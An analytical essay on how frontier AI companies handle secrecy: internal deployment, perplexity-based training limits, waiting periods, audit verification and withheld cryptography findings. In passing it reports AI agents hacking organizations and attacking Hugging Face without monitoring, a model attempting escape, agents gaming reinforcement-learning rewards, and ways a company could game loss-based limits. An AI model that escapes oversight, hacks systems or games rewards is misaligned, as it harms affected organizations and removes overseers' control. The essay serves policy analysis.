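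*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) describes three options that staff were debating: keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group of outsiders, or stop training stronger models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

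The account relies on unnamed sources, but statements from both companies support parts of it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote a week after the story appeared that the company had pushed back releases and delayed training its next model. Two days before the story, OpenAI had published a chart of its models' progress that includes an unreleased model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this model is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The chart does not show how dangerous the model is.

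Anthropic makes a good point about internal models. Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from misusing it, but the model can still act on its own, and it may have fewer safeguards than a released model. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that companies often had not deployed safeguards on their internal models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three organizations.

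A company has to switch off a model's refusals to test how well it can hack, but it has much less reason to switch off monitoring, because monitoring does not hide what the model can do. Chan also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release "maybe have not been representative" of where they use the model. A system card may therefore reveal little about the months before release. California receives summaries of risks from internal use, but these are confidential.

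### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, argued against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He predicted that the first company to build AGI would probably use it internally to speed up its research while the public knew little about it.

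He thought this was unsafe because only a small group inside the company would know enough to check whether the model was aligned. That group would be under pressure to move fast and prone to groupthink, and most of the scientists who might spot its mistakes would be outside it. He thought it was unethical because a few executives, perhaps with some officials, would control a technology that could give them enormous power, and everyone else would have had no say.

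Events in 2026 support the first argument fairly well. Two outside researchers exposed the German wiki incident, and METR's investigators corrected OpenAI's explanation of what its agents had been trying to do at Hugging Face. The second argument depends more on how powerful AI becomes.

One objection is that announcing a breakthrough makes rivals speed up. Kokotajlo once believed this. He came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out by spying, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while the American public did not. This is a reasonable answer if rivals are already using all the resources they can, but an announcement can also help them decide what to use those resources on.

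Openness could also help reckless developers, who could use a careful company's discoveries without copying its precautions. This is a strong reason not to publish training methods. Disclosing that a model tried to escape carries less of this risk, because a reckless developer would learn mainly that its own model might do the same. Kokotajlo's argument therefore best supports disclosing what internal models can do and how they fail.

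Measurements of general capability are harder to classify. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites OpenAI's published figures as evidence that developers could still make large gains in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Any competitor who had doubted this could draw the same conclusion from the figures.

### Limits based on perplexity

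On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, but a developer could pass each one only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is about right if each company decides for itself when a limit may rise, but too harsh if somebody independent decides.

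Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes a model as a predictor trained on a very large amount of data. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

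log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

Suppose a model predicts four tokens of computer code and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.25. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −2.77, an average of −0.69 per token, so the log-perplexity is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

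*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He says he does not know what those capabilities will be, and he expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. Developers would therefore agree on a limit and not cross it until they reached a specific milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written chain of thought. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

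OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times the earlier rate of improvement. Outsiders could see that released models were improving quickly, but without these figures they could not tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

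The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI used a small amount of its private code as the test, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with log-probabilities that add up to −90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's window, and the first to be far from it. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, as long as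 both companies used the same text.

### Anthropic's figures and Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, noted that companies rarely share such data, and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

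The first is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures Kaplan used, with an index of general capability beside them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
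| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan's examples come from a period when OpenAI was improving its models mostly through later training, so they may understate how much loss matters now that it is falling quickly. They still show that a company could build a much stronger model while staying within the limit.

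Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how quickly models would still improve under a perplexity limit. Among open models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could roughly halve the speed of progress.

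Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss by altering how it trains or tests a model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once. To catch subtler versions, auditors would have to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

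The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI's August report partly supports this, because its agents could earn unintended rewards during reinforcement learning for getting around obstacles.

Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could use them all at once if it broke the agreement or the limit rose. They would still support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because it would create a standard that developers could improve later, but they would prefer that it also restrict research into pretraining methods.

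Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed something similar, with figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Such a combination would be harder to game than loss alone. But a company could more easily dispute whether it had crossed a limit, especially if only one measure had passed the threshold.

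### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development, partly because AI was increasingly building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on November 30 and proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The government could also have the power to block training or releases.

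Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. The effect of either wait depends on how long a company takes to build each generation. The table below shows how many generations a company could build in a year if work on the next model stopped entirely during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

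Staff would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the effect would be smaller in practice. A wait matters more as AI speeds up research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down. Fourteen days would have little effect on a company that takes four months to develop each generation of models.

The difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone shows how much restraint one company thinks it can exercise alone. Anthropic did make a larger sacrifice by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay.

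Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had kept to the waiting period. They would have to know when a model counts as new, since staff could start using an unfinished version before training ends. They would also have to know what staff used the model for, because the rule concerns work that improves the capabilities of future models, and staff might use the same model both for safety research and to make training faster.

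### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses build. Olson reports that Sacks has also pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

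The cost argument is strong for audits and embedded evaluators, because a small company would pay about as much for them as a large one. A law could avoid most of this problem by covering only the most capable models, but safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

The worry that these proposals would preserve the leader's advantage is more convincing for some than for others. A perplexity limit would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up until they reached the limit too. An equal waiting period would apply to every company, but would reduce the leader's advantage in having the best model to do its research. A government power to block new training runs could protect the leader if officials used it mainly against newcomers.

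*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking capture would probably oppose both positions. But Anthropic still has its own interests at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf added that bank examiners, to whom Amodei compares embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training partly answers this objection.

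### What rivals would have to see

If companies agreed on a limit, each would want proof that the others were keeping to it, because a company that secretly broke it could win the race. Much of that proof is information the companies now keep secret.

| Information | What a rival could check | How companies treated it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of every model, including unreleased ones | Whether a company had passed a perplexity limit | OpenAI and Anthropic had published curves, each measured on its own code |
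| Training data and algorithms | Whether it had manipulated the loss | Trade secrets |
| Methods and results of reinforcement learning | Whether models had grown stronger in ways loss does not capture | Mostly secret |
| Division of computing power | Whether it had moved resources into a new training run | Mostly secret, though Anthropic had published a snapshot |
| Dates and logs of internal use | Whether it had observed a waiting period | Internal, apart from what companies chose to announce |

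Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more important. A month before Anthropic published its curve, it had redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, quoted by Mowshowitz, strongly suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic decided within a month that it could publish figures it had treated as too sensitive. OpenAI's disclosure may have made that decision easier, since Anthropic was no longer the only company revealing such information to competitors.

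Third parties could check compliance without rivals having to see everything themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test for all frontier companies. The third party would have to keep the test's text secret, since a company could otherwise train on it. It could then announce only whether each model was within the limit, which would reveal less than the exact loss. Embedded evaluators could inspect the algorithms, data and logs and report only violations. Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance.

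The hardest thing to prove is that a company has listed all its models, since it could report every loss accurately and still leave a model out. A large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an auditor with complete records of the company's computing, including what it rents from cloud providers, could look for chips that no listed model accounts for. A short run of reinforcement learning on an existing model would be much easier to hide, and Kaplan's figures suggest that such training can add a great deal of capability without changing the loss.

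## Findings withheld for safety

The strongest recent case for secrecy concerns findings that are dangerous to share, such as a method for breaking encryption. Anyone who learns the method can use it, and the rest of the world may need years to switch to stronger encryption. By contrast, an auditor can usually inspect a company's computing records or its list of models without endangering anyone.

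### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered that some cryptography now used to secure the internet is weaker than people had believed. The weakness is in the mathematics rather than in a programming mistake. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose to withstand future quantum computers.

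The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both companies now plan to finish switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

The public had first heard of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which includes their endorsement, does not mention the discoveries.

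On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

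### How coordinated disclosure works

Software security has a well-tested way to handle dangerous findings. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets a web page take over a visitor's computer. The researcher privately tells the browser's maker how to reproduce it. The maker confirms the flaw and releases an update that fixes it. The researcher then publishes the details, so that other programmers can avoid the same mistake and users who haven't updated know they are at risk.

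Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. If not, the team usually publishes anyway. Without that threat, a company could leave a flaw unfixed for years while the researcher kept quiet. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affected and when the deadline would expire, while still withholding the technical details.

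### When the flaw is in a standard

Every step is harder when the flaw is in a shared standard, because there is no single maker to notify and a secret gets harder to keep as more companies learn it. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. He privately told the main software makers, who released fixes together in July. He planned to explain the flaw a month later, but outsiders worked it out and the details became public within two weeks.

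Those companies could repair the flaw with an update. But if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, organizations have to replace the method in every browser, payment system and piece of equipment that uses it. Under an executive order from June 2026, US agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The NSA warned that organizations buying equipment without the new methods may later have to replace it at great expense.

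Replacing the method also does nothing for messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years, then some data is at risk whenever

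*x* + *y* > *z*.

For example, a hospital may need to keep records private for 20 years and take 4 years to replace its encryption. If attackers can break the old encryption 10 years from now, they will be able to read records sent just before the switch for the last 14 of the 20 years they should stay private. The hospital can estimate *x* and *y* itself, but it needs help estimating *z*, which the withheld findings would provide.

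Cryptographers usually publish theoretical weaknesses early, partly to give organizations time to respond. In 2005 researchers described an attack on SHA-1, then a common method for computing hashes. Nobody publicly carried out a full attack until 2017, so organizations had 12 years' warning, although many still hadn't replaced SHA-1 by then.

Partial disclosure can also cause problems. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) called the process "messy and confusing" and described how people made alarming guesses about the missing details. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worried that organizations would panic and switch too quickly, which costs more than a planned change and can knock important systems offline. Some specialists tried to infer the affected algorithms from the government's own advice. Officials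 can make their advice more useful to defenders by being more specific, but this also helps attackers work out where to look.

Organizations can prepare without knowing what the flaw is by building systems that let them quickly replace one encryption method with another. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends this as part of the move to the post-quantum standards. This ability would also be useful if someone later found a weakness in those standards.

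### Cryptography research that Anthropic published

Anthropic has published some of its findings about cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic published both attacks because neither affected any system in use.

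In November, Anthropic took more care with its results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. It sent them to several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them two weeks later. In the meantime, the cryptographers formed a review group. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the group's launch on November 29. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) found that the new attack needs far more computation to break the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. It advised organizations to continue moving to those standards. The assessment came out on the same day as the results, so readers had an independent opinion from the start. The secret findings are harder to handle this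 way because they affect methods people rely on now.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion, to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5.

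OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to GPT-2 so they could study how dangerous it was. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version about half its size that was already public. Another group found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

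The staged release probably deserves little credit for that. In August two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, which they trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could have done so for more than two months before OpenAI's release. More likely, GPT-2 was not very useful for these purposes, since its text often wandered off the subject and people could already write spam cheaply. OpenAI could not have been sure of this in February, so some caution was reasonable.

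### The restriction on Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model.

Epoch AI's later review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. The danger was therefore real, but less sweeping than some of the publicity suggested. The finding supports the restriction fairly well, because attackers break into systems by exploiting flaws.

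If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, the restriction might have been useful until around November, when other developers would have caught up. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The head start before that launch was nine weeks, long enough to repair many individual flaws but much too short to replace old software that nobody maintains.

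### Four tests for withholding

These cases suggest four questions to ask a company that withholds a finding for safety. Can it describe a specific harm that publication would make more likely? Has it told someone who can reduce that harm? Has it set a date to publish the finding or at least review the decision? Can someone independent check its claims?

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Cryptography findings |
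|---|---|---|---|
| Specific harm | Several kinds of misuse, with little evidence of how likely they were | Attacks on widely used software | Attacks on encryption in use, but of unknown severity |
| Recipient who can act | Researchers could study misuse but not prevent it | Software makers could repair flaws | Government can speed up replacement |
| End date | A promised review after six months | Public model of the same class after nine weeks | None announced |
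| Independent check | Outside researchers and a public copy | Software makers could confirm flaws, and Epoch AI reviewed public evidence | Confirmation by the NCSC, but no public expert review |

The Mythos restriction is the best justified overall. The possible harm from GPT-2 was the weakest reason for withholding, but its staged release was an experiment with few drawbacks, and OpenAI ended it once the evidence looked reassuring. The reason for secrecy is strongest for the cryptography findings, though they also have the weakest limits on how that secrecy is used.

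The NSA, which received the findings, protects American government networks but also breaks other countries' codes, so it may benefit from a weakness that others haven't repaired. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, which outsiders cannot determine. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, would be a more natural source of advice for hospitals and banks. But in its December 3 statement, NIST named no algorithms and, in Soghoian's reading, did not address the secret findings.

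The government may also want more control over such research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed people, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was considering rules that would require significant code-breaking results to be shown to it first and people doing sensitive work to hold US security clearances. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such findings and when.

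An end date matters because the secret probably won't last. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If so, someone else could find the same weaknesses within months, while replacing the encryption will take years. Attackers also now know there is something to find. Keeping the method secret still makes their work harder, but defenders can't assume it will stay secret until they have replaced the encryption.

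The companies and the government could publish in stages, naming the affected algorithms first, which would help organizations decide what to replace, and publishing the method later. The first half of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved their own systems, would be a natural time to review the decision. If most other organizations were still exposed then, publishing everything would be dangerous, but the companies could explain the delay and set another date.

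Outsiders could check some kinds of attack more easily than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack, like the one on a weaker version of HAWK, by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret key. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right claim. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which kind of attack they found.

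A few outside cryptographers could check the work in confidence and publish only their opinion of its severity, much as the review group did for the lattice results. Security clearances would make this harder, because many leading cryptographers are not American. One of Reuters' sources said some of them fear that the government will classify their own work and forbid them to see it.

### Can safety be an excuse?

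A company can have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same information, and OpenAI cited both for leaving details out of its GPT-4 report. Restricting a powerful model can also advertise it. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were then trying to reassure governments about risk while convincing investors that their businesses were sound and growing fast.

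When a company withholds a finding citing safety, and secrecy also helps its share price, the public usually can't tell which motive mattered more. The company's own executives may not agree either. The financial benefit doesn't make a dangerous finding less dangerous, so outsiders can judge the decision better by asking what the withheld information would let someone do.

On that basis, there are strong reasons to withhold the cryptographic methods but much weaker ones to withhold the exact dates, because knowing when researchers found a weakness does little to help an attacker use it. The dates might tell rivals something about how capable the unreleased models were. They would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public. Project Zero's practice suggests that the date of a private report can be public while the flaw remains secret.

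Anthropic's earlier publications are some evidence that it withholds cryptographic findings because they could do harm. It published the attacks on HAWK and the reduced AES, and the lattice results, even though competitors could learn from them what its models could do. But publishing impressive results is also good advertising, so this record doesn't rule out a commercial motive for withholding others.

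The companies could make their claims easier to check later without revealing anything useful now. Each could write down its findings, add random text so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish a hash of the document. When the findings became public, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the company had not changed them. This would stop a company from later exaggerating what it had known in 2026, though it would not prove that secrecy had been necessary.
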